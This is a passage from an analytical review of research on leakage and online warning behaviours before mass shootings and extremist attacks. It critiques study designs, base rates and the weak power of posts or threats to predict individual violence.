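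The same pattern appears in the figures for lone-actor terrorists that McBride and colleagues cite from Schuurman and colleagues (2017). Of those attackers, 86% had told others of their extremist beliefs and 58% had indicated that they were involved in violent activities, but only 26% had shared specific details of their plans. Among the mass shooters studied by Peterson and colleagues, 35 of 170 (21%) had leaked specific plans for a mass shooting, and another 44 had threatened violence more generally. A single leakage rate therefore combines statements that would alarm almost anyone with remarks that most listeners would dismiss. Before the 2009 shootings in Binghamton, New York, for example, the attacker told a coworker that he would like to shoot the president, then said he was joking. Lankford and colleagues count that remark as leakage, although he went on to attack other people.

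They also suggest that the deadliest attackers leaked more often than the FBI's active shooters because longer planning left more time to let something slip. Nearly all of the deadliest had planned for more than six months, compared with about 18% in the FBI's sample. This explanation is plausible, but the deadliest attacks also get the most thorough investigations, which are more likely to find leaks. Two official reports on the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, published in 2013 and 2014, did not mention that somebody had told police about the attacker's threats to kill his mother and children at the school. The FBI released that information in 2017, so a researcher who coded the case in 2016 would have missed it. New documents are rarely still being released five years after a shooting with one or two victims.

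The terrorism data are also incomplete, because McBride and colleagues could not identify a perpetrator for 237 of the 599 attacks in their period. Attackers who reveal their plans are presumably easier to catch, so the rate of disclosure may be higher among identified attackers than among terrorists in general. The public record is slanted as well, since prosecutors have a motive to present the accused as malevolent and to play down any mental illness. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Data Sheet* (2025) warns that such problems make the data unsuitable for predictive modelling.

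Hagy's *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage*, an analysis of the same database published in August 2026, found that offenders who sought fame were about three times as likely as the others to leak in the narrow sense. Those obsessed with mass violence were about seven times as likely. Hagy replaced missing information with the most common value for each variable, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

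Peterson and colleagues found no association between leakage and fame-seeking after adjusting for other factors, but only 12 of their 170 attackers were seeking fame, so they could easily have missed one. Leakage was associated with suicidal feelings and, more strongly, with earlier counselling, and they interpret it as a cry for help. Both findings come from comparing attackers with one another, so an assessor can't use them to judge whether a teenager obsessed with earlier shootings is likely to commit one.

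### What one attacker's posts revealed in advance

The timing of a post matters as much as its content. *Preattack warning behaviors in the digital space* (2025) examines the online activity of one American attacker who wanted fame. Long before the shooting, he posted on YouTube, Twitter and a forum for people fascinated by the Columbine attack. Immediately before it, he uploaded audio recordings and scanned pages of his diary. Together, this material clearly showed seven of the eight warning behaviours.

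Anyone who followed his accounts could have seen the earlier posts in time to report them, but the recordings and diary pages became public when there was almost no time left to act. The count of seven covers both, so someone reading only the earlier posts might have found fewer.

The researchers also knew whose accounts to read. Before the attack, an observer would have had to pick the attacker out from the forum's other members, who presumably were all interested in school shootings.

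### Plots that somebody stopped

Foiled attacks are a partial check, because they show leakage that led somebody to act. *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) covers 546 mass shootings and plots in the United States between 2000 and 2019, 176 of them aimed at schools. In 94 of the school cases, somebody stopped the plan before the attack began, and in another 16 the attack began but injured no victims. Leakage was the main reason for the outcome in 72 of these 110 cases. In 19 others, somebody discovered the plan through suspicious behaviour or planning materials.

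The people who raised the alarm were usually close by and had no special training. In one case, pupils overheard a 13-year-old threatening to shoot students and staff. Police then found a list of targets, a drawing of the school's layout, a rifle and 100 rounds of ammunition at his home. In another, a student secretly photographed two 16-year-olds discussing an attack and told the school's police officer. A drugstore clerk called the police after developing photographs of a 19-year-old surrounded by guns, the day before he planned to attack his college.

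Hagy describes a more recent case, that of a Maryland teenager arrested in April 2024. He belonged to a Discord chat whose members glorified school shootings, but the warning to police came from someone who had been in hospital with him and had learned from him about a document setting out his plans.

Of the 176 school cases, 53% were foiled plots, compared with 13% of the 370 cases aimed at other places. Two people had planned the attack together in 27 of the foiled school plots, but in only one of the 52 attacks that killed fewer than four people and none of the 14 that killed four or more. Two people planning an attack have to talk about it, which gives others more chances to overhear. The average age was 19 in the foiled school plots and 26 in the completed attacks. Silva and Greene-Colozzi suggest that older attackers are better at avoiding discovery, and note that they more often have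 no current connection to the school.

These comparisons are also biased because a plot can be counted as foiled only if somebody discovered it, so leakage is bound to be common among foiled plots. If a pupil plans an attack, tells nobody and gives up the idea, no database will include him. It is also uncertain how many of the foiled plotters would have carried out an attack. The evidence of intent is strong for a boy with a rifle and a target list, but weaker for two boys who talked about an attack and looked up ways of getting guns.

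Leakage does not reliably lead to prevention. In the study by Schildkraut and colleagues, observers reported 66 of the 150 attackers who had leaked their plans, and 45 of those reports reached the police, yet all 66 still attacked. Many other observers said nothing. *Leveraging Social Networks to Prevent Mass Public Shootings*, by Greene-Colozzi, Schildkraut and colleagues, cites Secret Service research in which at least one person had noticed warning signs and kept quiet before 66% of school attacks. In averted cases, 43% of observers had also failed to act. The first figure is a share of attacks and the second is a share of observers, so they do not show that silence is rarer in averted cases. They do suggest that one person speaking up can be enough to prevent an attack.

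### How many people who leak go on to attack

All these rates come from studies that started with attackers and looked back for leakage. The rates cannot be used to estimate what share of leakers go on to attack, because the studies include no leakers who did not attack.

The likelihood that someone who talks about committing a mass shooting will carry one out depends on how many people say such things. Schildkraut and colleagues counted 378 attackers over 26 years, or between 14 and 15 a year. If 86% of them leak their plans, that is about 12 people a year. Suppose that one American in 1,000, or about 340,000 people, says something comparable each year. About 1 in 28,000 of them would then carry out a mass shooting. If only one American in 100,000 says such things, the figure is about 1 in 280.

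Replacing 86% with the minimum of 40% would roughly halve both probabilities, but the unknown number of harmless leakers changes them a hundredfold. An individual risk score therefore depends much less on whether 40%, 60% or 86% of attackers leak than on the number of harmless leakers, which none of these studies measured.

Lankford and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common such statements are in the general population. They ask whether somebody who announces that he will become a school shooter is extremely likely, moderately likely or very unlikely to do it. Researchers can find out only by following people who made such statements, whether or not they became violent.

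A comparison with other people would also have to correct for how much more closely investigators examine attackers. Schildkraut and colleagues collected about 900 pages of records per shooting, and nobody compiles records like that on people who never hurt anyone. After an attack, police search the attacker's phone and interview his relatives, who reconsider old conversations knowing what he did. A month before the 2015 shooting at Umpqua Community College in Oregon, the attacker recommended a video of a real killing in an online post. Lankford and colleagues list the post among his leakage. Other people very likely recommended the same video, but no investigator had a reason to collect their posts.

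Hindsight also weakens the conclusion of Lankford and colleagues that most of the 15 deadliest attacks were preventable. Before seven of the attacks, the police had heard of the attacker's interest in killing people. But whether they should have recognized the danger depends partly on how many similar reports they were handling and how those turned out, which the study does not cover.

Researchers who study attackers can fairly reply that their work still shows where warning was available, which is useful even without an estimate of the individual's risk. In the Rockefeller data, the people who most often noticed leakage were friends the attacker knew in person (37 cases), parents or guardians (35) and coworkers (33). Friends known only online noticed it in 13. An anonymous tip line received a report about only one of the 175 attackers. The records show a referral for threat assessment for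 only six, between 39 and 787 days before the shooting, but for most of the others it is unclear whether there was a referral. Greene-Colozzi and colleagues traced 76 people around the attacker in Parkland, Florida, and found that nearly all of them had noticed something worrying, but few were in touch with one another.

A school can act on this by giving pupils somebody they trust to tell, and by sending all reports about the same person to one place. If Peterson and colleagues are right that much leakage is a cry for help, offering help is also a sensible response to the many people who would never have attacked anyone. Easier reporting will also bring in more reports about such people, and a team cannot estimate how many from case studies of attackers.

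## What became of people who made threats

Researchers can follow people who made threats and count how many later became violent. *Threats to kill* (Warren, Mullen and colleagues, 2007) did this in the Australian state of Victoria, where courts convicted 668 people of making threats to kill in 1993 and 1994. The researchers traced 613 of them in police records ten years later. By then 44% had a new conviction for a violent offence, 19 people (3.1%) had committed a homicide, and eight more had a conviction for attempted murder.

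Nineteen of the 613 people killed someone over the ten years, a rate of about 310 per 100,000 a year, compared with 5 per 100,000 in the earlier examples. Warren and colleagues put the homicide rate at more than 100 times what they would expect by chance, and rejected the claim, common in the literature at the time, that threats do not predict violence. Convictions miss a good deal of violence, so the true share who became violent is probably above 44%.

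Even so, a prediction that any one of these people would kill would have been wrong 97% of the time. Warren and colleagues tried to identify the violent ones with a formula that combined mental disorder, substance misuse, a young age at first conviction and the absence of earlier convictions. For violence of any kind, the formula had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 71%, giving a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the same ratio held for homicide, being flagged would raise a person's estimated chance of killing from 3% to about 7%. That may be an overestimate, because they tested the formula on the same people they used to build it. The link between violence and the absence of earlier convictions also needs confirming in another sample, since a criminal record normally indicates higher risk.

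### Why convicted threateners are not typical posters

For 60% of the 613 people, the threat was a minor part of more serious offending that had brought them to court. Most knew the person they threatened, who was a partner or relative in 38% of cases and a stranger in 6%. The convictions came ten years before Facebook launched, and where the records showed how the person had made the threat, 87% had spoken it and 9% had telephoned.

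For a case to be included, the threat also had to frighten the victim, somebody had to report it, and a court had to convict. Warren and colleagues cite crime surveys in which 1.5% to 2% of people said that a threat had frightened them in the past year. Victoria had more than 3 million adults, so those rates would mean at least 45,000 frightened people a year, compared with about 334 convictions. Many of the 45,000 would have faced threats of something less than death, but convicted threateners are clearly unusual among people who make threats.

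However, the other offending does not explain all of the danger. Warren and colleagues looked separately at 207 people whose threat was their main or only offence and who did not go to prison for it. A third of them were later convicted of violence, and five (2.4%) killed someone. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, but even 1% over ten years is far above the rate in the general population.

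Psychiatric samples also consist of people who were already known to professionals, such as the 144 people in *A clinical study of those who utter threats to kill* (2011), a later study by Warren's group. Rates of violence in such samples can be very high. In *No Idle Threat* (2019), which drew on incident reports about 236 people in the Australian civil psychiatric system, 55% of threats led to violence. A hospital could reasonably use that figure when a patient threatens a nurse, but a school could not use it to assess a screenshot of a stranger's post.

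### Threats reported in Florida schools

School records cover a much wider range of threats, including jokes and false rumours. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2025), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, examined 14,126 cases from 1,692 Florida schools. They counted 1,533 attacks (10.9% of cases), of which 38 caused a serious injury.

The abstract gives the rate of serious injury as 0.4%, but 38 in 14,126 is 0.27%, the rate of 27 in 10,000 used in the earlier calculations. Cornell's (2025) slides, *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment and How It Works*, show 38 serious injuries among 9,876 cases, which is 0.38%. The published percentage therefore probably leaves out cases with no record of whether anyone was hurt. Using 0.27% means counting those cases as harmless, while using 0.4% means assuming that they resembled the rest.

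The 1,533 incidents counted as attacks must include many that never reached a victim. *School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023) reports on the same statewide data and counts 843 threats that pupils carried out and 916 that they tried to carry out before someone stopped them. Most of the attacks that did reach a victim were probably fights, and "serious injury" meant a broken bone or a stay in hospital.

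What best separated the cases that ended in an attack was how seriously the school's team had taken the threat. Kerere and colleagues found that the odds of an attack were about 12 times as high for a serious threat to fight as for a case in which the team saw no threat, and 13 times as high for a serious threat to kill or use a weapon. The pupil's background mattered much less. The largest such difference was for pupils who received free or cheaper school meals, whose odds were 1.8 times those of other pupils. Maeng and colleagues give the outcomes for 14,345 cases:

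| Team's judgement | Cases | Carried out | Attempted but stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2,957 | 64 (2.2%) | 31 (1.0%) |
| Threat without serious intent | 8,667 | 312 (3.6%) | 405 (4.7%) |
| Serious threat to hit or fight | 2,026 | 376 (18.6%) | 326 (16.1%) |
| Serious threat to kill, rape or injure with a weapon | 695 | 87 (12.5%) | 149 (21.4%) |

Teams had judged the threat serious in 463 of the 839 cases where the pupil carried it out (55%), and in 17% of the remaining cases. That is a likelihood ratio of 3.3, enough to help a team decide where to spend its time. But in the other 376 cases where the pupil carried out the threat, the team had judged it not serious or not a threat at all.

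The records probably misstate the teams' accuracy, partly because a correct warning looks like a false alarm when the attack is prevented. Maeng and colleagues also suspect that some schools recorded a fight that had happened before the assessment. One district accounted for 138 of the 312 attacks in the second row. There is no comparison group because Florida requires every school to use threat assessment.

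The severity of a threat was a poor guide to how much harm followed. Pupils carried out serious threats to fight more often than serious threats to kill, and only four of the 33 serious injuries in this version of the data followed a serious threat to kill, rape or use a weapon. Schools did not record injuries for about 40% of the attacks, so the exact split of injuries between types of threat is uncertain.

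Cornell, who developed the assessment model that Florida used and has a financial interest in training for it, reports no shootings or deaths in the research on the model. Even if there were no deaths in 14,126 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 4,700, so the Florida data can't show how likely a reported pupil is to kill. Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, describes a Colorado student who killed another student and himself in 2013 after a team had assessed him as a low-level risk.

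Rates of serious injury were similar elsewhere. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 2,349 cases in five states, with 234 attacks (10%) and seven serious injuries (0.3%). An earlier study by Kerere, Cornell and Maeng of 621 Florida cases from 2020–21 found a higher rate of attempts (17%) but only three serious injuries (0.5%).

### Warning behaviours in threateners who did not attack

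Almond and colleagues provide the comparison group that the case studies of attackers lacked. They studied 257 adults in the United States and Canada who had threatened a person, group or organisation between 2015 and 2020. After the threat, 133 committed or attempted violence and 124 did neither. The study excluded anyone who made the threat in the same situation as the violence, such as a robber threatening a victim.

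Most percentages in the published table are shares of all 257 people, which makes the signs look rarer than they were. The percentages below are shares of each group.

| Warning behaviour | Violent (133) | Not violent (124) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 81 (61%) | 17 (14%) | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 83 (62%) | 19 (15%) | 4.1 |
| Identification | 82 (62%) | 20 (16%) | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 86 (65%) | 21 (17%) | 3.8 |
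| Pathway (planning or preparation) | 91 (68%) | 23 (19%) | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 81 (61%) | 23 (19%) | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 89 (67%) | 38 (31%) | 2.2 |
| Direct threat to the target | 111 (83%) | 91 (73%) | 1.1 |

Leakage was the most informative sign. Sending the threat directly to the target was almost uninformative, with a ratio of 1.1. Everyone in the sample had made some kind of threat, so this ratio does not compare people who make threats with people who never do.

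The signs also overlapped heavily. An odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of violence are with a sign than without it. Taken one at a time, planning, energy burst and novel aggression each have an odds ratio of about 9 in these counts. When Almond and colleagues put the three into one model, the ratios fell to 3.95 for planning, 3.49 for energy burst and 2.91 for novel aggression. Someone who showed all three had about 40 times the odds of someone who showed none, whereas multiplying the separate ratios would have given nearly 800. Leakage dropped out of the model because it added little once the other three were known.

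Even these figures are probably too high. Almond and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them $7.50 each. Participants reported both the warning behaviours and the violence in the same survey, sometimes years afterwards. A man who hit his neighbour may be more likely to remember having been obsessed with him than a man who calmed down without hitting anyone.

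Some answers may be false. The researchers asked participants at the start and end how they knew the person they had threatened, and discarded the 88 of 345 people whose two answers did not match. This check would miss anyone who always chose the first option and said yes to everything, and a few such people would make every sign look related to violence. But direct threats were unrelated to the other seven signs, so careless agreement cannot explain the whole pattern.

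The reports of killing are the hardest to believe. Twenty-four participants, or 9% of the sample, said they had committed or attempted homicide after their threat. Among the convicted threateners in Victoria, the figure was 4.4% over ten years. People who have recently killed someone are also much more likely to be in prison than at home and able to take a paid survey. Removing all 24 would lower the ratio for leakage only from 4.4 to 3.8, even if every one of them had reported leakage. But if their answers about homicide are false, other answers in the survey probably are too.

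Almond and colleagues also defined violence broadly, to include shoving, spitting, throwing things and unwanted touching, so their ratio of 4.4 may not hold for shootings. A team cannot use the ratio to raise its estimate of a pupil's risk further if the pupil was reported because of leakage.

### How common it is to think about shooting someone

In a University of Michigan survey of 7,034 adults published in March 2026, 3.3% said they had "seriously thought about shooting another person" in the past year, and 7.3% said they had done so at some time in their lives (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers 1 June 2026*, 2026). HealthDay (2026) puts the national totals at 8.7 million and 19.4 million adults.

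The FBI's murder rate for 2025 implies about 14,000 victims in the United States that year. Even if a different one of the 8.7 million had killed each victim, only about 1 in 620 of them would have killed someone. The real share must be lower, because some killers use other weapons and many had not thought about killing beforehand. Brian Hicks, the psychologist who led the survey, points out that a small share of so many people still accounts for tens of thousands of deaths and injuries a year.

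About 21% of those who had thought about shooting someone had told another person. If that share also applies to a single year, about 1.8 million adults a year have such thoughts and tell somebody. The Rockefeller data imply that about 12 mass shooters a year reveal violent thoughts or plans beforehand, which would be roughly 1 in 150,000 of those adults. The 1.8 million is much larger than the 340,000 people assumed earlier because it includes people who made remarks about a single enemy or a former partner. People who name a school and a day are a far smaller group, whose size the survey did not measure.

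Of those who had thought about shooting someone, 8% said they had taken a gun to a particular place intending to use it. That would be about 1.6 million adults over their lifetimes. The figure is based on around 40 respondents, so a few careless answers could inflate it a good deal. If it is even roughly right, many people turn back at a very late stage, and a team that finds someone with a gun and a destination may still be able to stop him and need not assume he was certain to shoot.

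### What an assessor can learn from a threat

In Victoria, the later violence was often against someone other than the person threatened. Only 85 of the 613 (14%) offended again against their original victim. Five of those victims were killed by the person who had threatened them, so most of the 19 killers killed someone else. An assessor who warns and protects only the person named in a threat could therefore leave other people exposed, such as a new partner.

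People who make threats may also be in danger themselves. Sixteen of the 613 killed themselves during the ten years, nearly as many as killed another person, and three more were killed by someone else. When a pupil writes that everyone will know his name on Friday, asking about suicide is as important as asking about weapons.

The wording of a threat also doesn't show how far a plan has gone. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* describes 77 adolescents whom doctors referred for psychiatric evaluation between November 2007 and June 2009, a period that includes Matti Saari's attack, because they had threatened a school massacre. The researchers concluded from the medical files that 46 had made no preparations and 20 had made some, while the files on the other 11 were unclear. They found a clear intention to attack in only 14. Just three had been joking, so most of those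 without a plan were still angry or unhappy enough to need help. According to *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, 17 of the 77 had made their threat on the internet.

Much of the information that helps to distinguish threateners is outside the threat itself. Almond and Douglas (2025), in *Differentiating between harmless and harmful threats*, compared a wider range of factors in the same 257 people. The best predictors of violence were past violence, earlier problems with treatment or supervision, the number of warning behaviours, a feeling of rejection by the victim, and recent substance use. The doubts about the online sample apply here too, but substance misuse also predicted violence in Victoria, where the outcomes came from police records. Police, courts and clinics hold the records of past violence and supervision, and friends or relatives are more likely than strangers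 online to know whether someone has started drinking heavily. An assessor has to ask them, because posts seldom mention any of this.

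## Comparing the posts of violent and non-violent extremists

To learn what sets future attackers apart, researchers need to compare them with people who hold similar views but do not act on them. Software trained to tell neo-Nazis from football fans would flag nearly every neo-Nazi, violent or not. *Faces of radicalism* (Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit a terrorist offence. The non-violent majority uses much the same vocabulary, so it writes most of the alarming language online.

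Researchers have compared the posts of violent and non-violent extremists in studies of convicted members of the English-speaking far right, users of a white-supremacist forum and Palestinian attackers. In each case they started with people already known to have been violent or not, so the scores are not the probability that a given poster will attack.

### Talk of weapons and logistics

*Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 right-wing extremists convicted of terrorism or hate-motivated offences with 48 who had no such conviction. The researchers identified the convicted group through news reports, court reports and terrorism databases, and the others through organisations that monitor the far right, such as the Anti-Defamation League. All 74 had used Iron March (a neo-Nazi forum), Gab (a social network) or Discord (a chat service). After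 removing very short posts and one extremely prolific user, the researchers had 119,473 posts.

A coder first read 32,785 posts by 20 of the users, ten from each group, and sorted them into nine categories without knowing which users had convictions. Two coders agreed closely in a check on 2,000 posts.

| Content | Share of posts, convicted | Share of posts, not convicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
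| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% | 13 |
| Offline action, such as leafleting | 0.81% | 0.28% | 2.9 |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% | 2.7 |
| Forming groups and recruiting | 2.94% | 1.29% | 2.3 |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% | 1.6 |
| Operational security | 1.56% | 1.10% | 1.4 |
| Sharing information | 5.88% | 4.34% | 1.4 |
| Debate within the group | 7.13% | 7.12% | 1.0 |
| Inciting others to violence | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.9 |

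The large ratio for weapons comes from comparing about 95 posts with about 12. The statistical test treated every post as independent, but only ten people wrote the 95, so one or two gun enthusiasts could have produced most of the difference.

Brown and colleagues then ran a topic model on the whole collection to find groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. The version that best matched the hand coding had four topics: online communication, hate speech, violent action and ideology. It described each post as a mixture of them, such as 40% hate speech, 40% violent action and 10% each of the other two.

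Finally, the researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees (here 100), to recognise posts by convicted users. The forests used the topic mixtures and, in most versions, the number of words, links and punctuation marks. A single post contains little information, so the researchers averaged these features over random sets of ten posts by the same user. They divided the users into five groups, trained a forest on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested on every group. Each person's posts stayed in the same group, so a forest could not score well merely by recognising someone's writing style.

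The best AUC was 0.713. The best accuracy was about 77%, but always guessing "not convicted" would have scored 73%, the share of sets that came from users without a conviction. The most accurate version had an F1 of about 0.43 and a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of about 0.64. These figures imply that it correctly flagged roughly 35% of the sets by convicted users and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 5. If fewer than 1% of radicals act violently, at least 19 in 20 such flags would be wrong.

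Much of this modest success depended on the form of the posts. With topics alone, the best AUC was 0.61, and adding length, links and punctuation raised it to 0.71. Convicted users wrote longer posts with more punctuation, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of emotional intensity. The difference may also come from the platforms they used. Before short posts were removed, 63% of the posts by unconvicted users were from Discord, compared with 29% of those by convicted users. People tend to write shorter messages in a chat service than on a forum, so the forests may partly have learned to recognise the platform. Testing on unseen users does not rule this out, because those users post on the same platforms.

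Violent action was the most informative topic, and more of it raised the estimated probability that the author had a conviction. Its vocabulary included "gun", "attack" and "police", but also "Charlottesville", "rally" and "torch", so the topic must partly reflect talk about the 2017 far-right rally there. More hate speech or ideology lowered the estimate slightly. However, the hand coding had found more hateful content among convicted users, so the evidence on hate speech is mixed. The four topic shares add up to 100%, so a post with more violent action must contain less of something else, and some of the apparent effect of hate speech may just reflect how much violent action the post contains.

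The University of Bath's press release about the study, *Potential terrorists can be identified from social media posts*, describes signals that "can predict" who is likely to commit a terrorist act, up to four years ahead. An AUC of 0.713 does not support such a confident claim about individuals. Brown and colleagues recommend the method only for sorting large amounts of material, alongside other evidence, and call it inappropriate to identify persons of concern with the algorithm alone. In triage, a sign that appears so early may help to decide whom to watch, but not who needs a visit this week.

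### How much people post, and what they urge others to do

The criminologist Ryan Scrivens and his colleagues studied the Canadian section of Stormfront, the oldest and largest white-supremacist forum. About 7,000 people had posted there. A former violent extremist who had spent more than ten years in the movement went through the usernames and identified 49 people known to have been violent offline and 50 who were active in the movement but, as far as the informant knew, not violent. The lead researcher asked for the reasons behind each choice, but all the labels depend on this one person's knowledge.

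*Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025) sums up the resulting studies. Violent users generally posted less than non-violent users, who also posted more of the content that police would consider threatening. Scrivens and Chermak therefore advise analysts to worry less about people who post a great deal and more about those who post little.

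The first study, summarised by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, tracked users' posting over time. Violent users posted more than non-violent users at first, then posted less and stopped sooner. Overall, violent users wrote 12,617 posts (about 257 each), while non-violent users wrote 17,659 (about 353 each).

However, 257 posts is a lot for this forum. The whole section contained about 125,000 posts, and users outside the two groups wrote about 14 each on average. The violent users were quiet only compared with other committed activists, and an analyst searching for infrequent posters would have had thousands of people to examine. The informant may also have recognised mainly the usernames that appeared often, in which case the sample would leave out violent people who hardly posted.

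Scrivens (2022), in *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, coded 3,000 posts from violent users, non-violent users and the rest of the forum for ideology, personal grievances and 23 signs of "mobilisation" adapted from an FBI list. According to the counts that GNET published, non-violent users' posts contained 277 instances of these mobilisation signs and violent users' posts contained 157. Most of the gap came from attempts to radicalise others or push them to act (150 against 46). Non-violent users also advocated violence more often (28 against 10). The only common sign that was clearly more frequent among violent users was posting extremist symbols and slogans (61 against 21).

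Later work on the same people complicates the advice to look for quiet users. GNET's *Examining online behaviours violent and non-violent right-wing extremists during peak posting days* (2024) compares the forum's busiest days, the top 1% by number of posts, with ordinary ones. On ordinary days non-violent users again showed more signs of mobilisation (140 against 79). On the busiest days violent users showed more (147 against 92), and they also advocated violence more often. A rule based on ordinary days would therefore pick out the wrong group on the busiest days.

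Scrivens, Wojciechowski and colleagues, in *Examining the Persisting and Desisting Online Posting Behaviors*, divided 64 users by whether they kept posting or stopped. The 17 violent users who kept posting were the most active group, though they posted relatively little ideological or mobilising content. The seven violent users who stopped had posted rarely, but much of what they did post urged others to act, and they became more active shortly before they stopped. Scrivens and colleagues warn that analysts who concentrate on people who post few messages may miss real threats. Seven people are too few to establish a pattern, and some may have stopped because they went to prison.

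None of these studies can show how users posted before an attack, because the researchers did not know when the violence happened. A user who stopped posting may have been planning an attack, hiding after one or serving a sentence for one.

### Sharing, being shared and knowing an attacker

Wolfowicz and colleagues had exact dates, and they measured behaviour more than wording. From a list of 150 people who carried out attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2018, they obtained public Facebook profiles for 48 Palestinian attackers. Half of the 48 used a knife or another blade, and nine used a vehicle.

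For each attacker, the researchers chose two men of about the same age, from the same area, who had published at least one radical post. Most were the attacker's Facebook friends. If he had hidden his friends list, they chose from people who had liked or commented on his posts. They then coded all 144 men's posts from the 100 days up to the attack.

| Over the 100 days | Attackers (48) | Non-violent (96) |
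|---|---|---|
| Posted about an attack by a Facebook friend | 54% | 22% |
| Average share of posts with radical content | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of posts passing on other people's content | 33% | 15% |
| Average share of posts consisting of the user's own text | 18% | 31% |
| Average number of times others shared each post | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Average posts per day | 0.56 | 0.47 |

With the other factors taken into account, a man who had posted about a friend's attack had about four times the odds of being an attacker. Each increase of one in the average number of shares per post multiplied the odds by nearly five. Radical content mattered less than its published odds ratio of 3.6 suggests, because that ratio compares a man whose posts were all radical with one who had no radical posts. The radical share of posts actually differed by 12 percentage points between the groups, which corresponds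 to odds only about 1.2 times as high. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they posted, unlike on Stormfront, where violent users posted less often.

The full model had an AUC of 0.856. It classified 78% of the men correctly, compared with 67% if every man had been labelled non-violent. It identified 28 of the 48 attackers and wrongly flagged 11 of the 96 other men, for a likelihood ratio of about 5. With a stricter cut-off, it identified 18 attackers and wrongly flagged two other men, which raises the ratio to 18. But with only two false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

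These results look better than those of Brown and colleagues partly because the test was easier. Wolfowicz and colleagues tested their model on the same 144 men they had used to build it, and it had 11 predictors for only 48 attackers. A model with so many predictors for so few attackers can fit chance patterns in the sample, so it would probably do worse on new people.

Some of the shares may also be a result of the attacks. When a man becomes famous for an attack, people go back to his old posts and share them. Wolfowicz and colleagues noticed the problem and replaced suspicious values in four profiles, but less obvious cases could remain. An analyst reading a profile before the attack would not see the later shares.

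The comparison group is also less extreme than its name suggests. A person needed only one radical post to be counted as a radical, and in a Palestinian poll from December 2014 that Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, 78% supported the increase in attempts to stab or run over Israelis. Many of the 96 may therefore have held opinions that were common in their town. The small difference in radical content between the groups is more informative as a result, because even these men devoted more than half of their posts to such content.

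### Opinion, grievance and planning as signals

| Kind of language | Brown and colleagues | Stormfront studies | Wolfowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology and hatred | Mixed: more hate in the hand-coded posts of convicted users, but both topics lowered the model's estimate | Less among violent users (748 signs against 1,328) | Slightly more among attackers |
| Personal grievance | No separate category | Rare in every group; less among violent users (48 against 87) | Not measured |
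| Urging others to act | No difference in incitement; more recruiting by convicted users | Less among violent users, except on the busiest days | Not measured |
| Weapons, logistics and planning | More among convicted users | Almost absent from every group | Not measured |

The most consistent finding across the studies is that extreme opinion is a poor guide to who will act. Many non-violent extremists express it at least as often as violent ones, and where violent people express more of it, the difference is small. HSToday's *The Role of Violent Conspiratorial Narratives* summarises a report on far-right manifestos from 2015 to 2020, in which both violent and non-violent authors described their enemies in dehumanising terms. A school or police unit that ranks cases by how hateful the posts are would therefore put many harmless people near the top.

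Research has only weakly tested whether personal grievances distinguish violent from non-violent extremists. Threat assessors often ask about a lost job or a humiliation, but people seldom wrote about such things on Stormfront. The grievance they mentioned most often was having been a target of prejudice. People are unlikely to discuss a divorce on a forum about race, so the low counts are poor evidence of whether grievances matter in a private message or an interview.

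Planning language is the best-supported signal, but almost all the evidence comes from Brown and colleagues. The Stormfront coders looked for questions about targets, illegal purchases, technical expertise and ways of avoiding the police. They found 14 instances in the 3,000 posts, of which four were by non-violent users, three by violent users and seven by the rest of the forum. That is too few to confirm or contradict the finding about logistics.

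There is less evidence on whether a change in someone's language is a warning sign. Scrivens and colleagues counted ideological and mobilisation posts at the beginning, middle and end of users' posting. The violent users who later stopped had the most posts of both kinds at the end, but there were only seven of them. Wolfowicz and colleagues treat a high share of radical posts over the whole 100 days as fixation, although fixation as a warning behaviour means a growing preoccupation. A man who has posted only radical content for five years would score higher than one who switched from football to martyrdom within a month, though the second would worry an assessor more.

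### Why the studies disagree about violent talk

Brown and colleagues found that talk of violent action was associated with people who acted, but on Stormfront the users who most often called for action were usually non-violent. The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The Stormfront measure of mobilisation consists largely of urging others to act, and Brown and colleagues found no difference in incitement. The differences they found were in talk of weapons, threats and practical arrangements. It is plausible that someone who tells others to fight often has no plan to do so himself, while someone who discusses ammunition and escape routes is closer to acting. The two studies still disagree about recruiting, which was more common among convicted users in one and among non-violent users in the other.

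The definition of action explains some of the rest. Brown and colleagues list 28 offences for their 26 offenders. Only ten were murders or assaults, and two were plots. The other 16 included seven cases of possessing weapons or terrorist material, three of making threats and three of distributing harmful content. A person who talks about guns online is more likely to own one illegally, and his posts may have led the police to search his home, so weapons talk could predict conviction without predicting violence. Someone convicted for an online threat may have done nothing but post.

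*More alike than unlike* (Stefanska and Carter, 2026) compared 163 men imprisoned for extremist offences in England and Wales, using prison case files instead of posts. It counted threats, incitement and possession of weapons without a plan as non-violent, and most of the offences in the other study might count as non-violent by that definition. The 79 violent men more often had a history of violence, relationship difficulties and attitudes that favoured violence. Major mental disorder was more common among the 84 non-violent men. Past violence also helped to distinguish the threateners in the North American survey, and it is more likely to appear in a police file than in a post.

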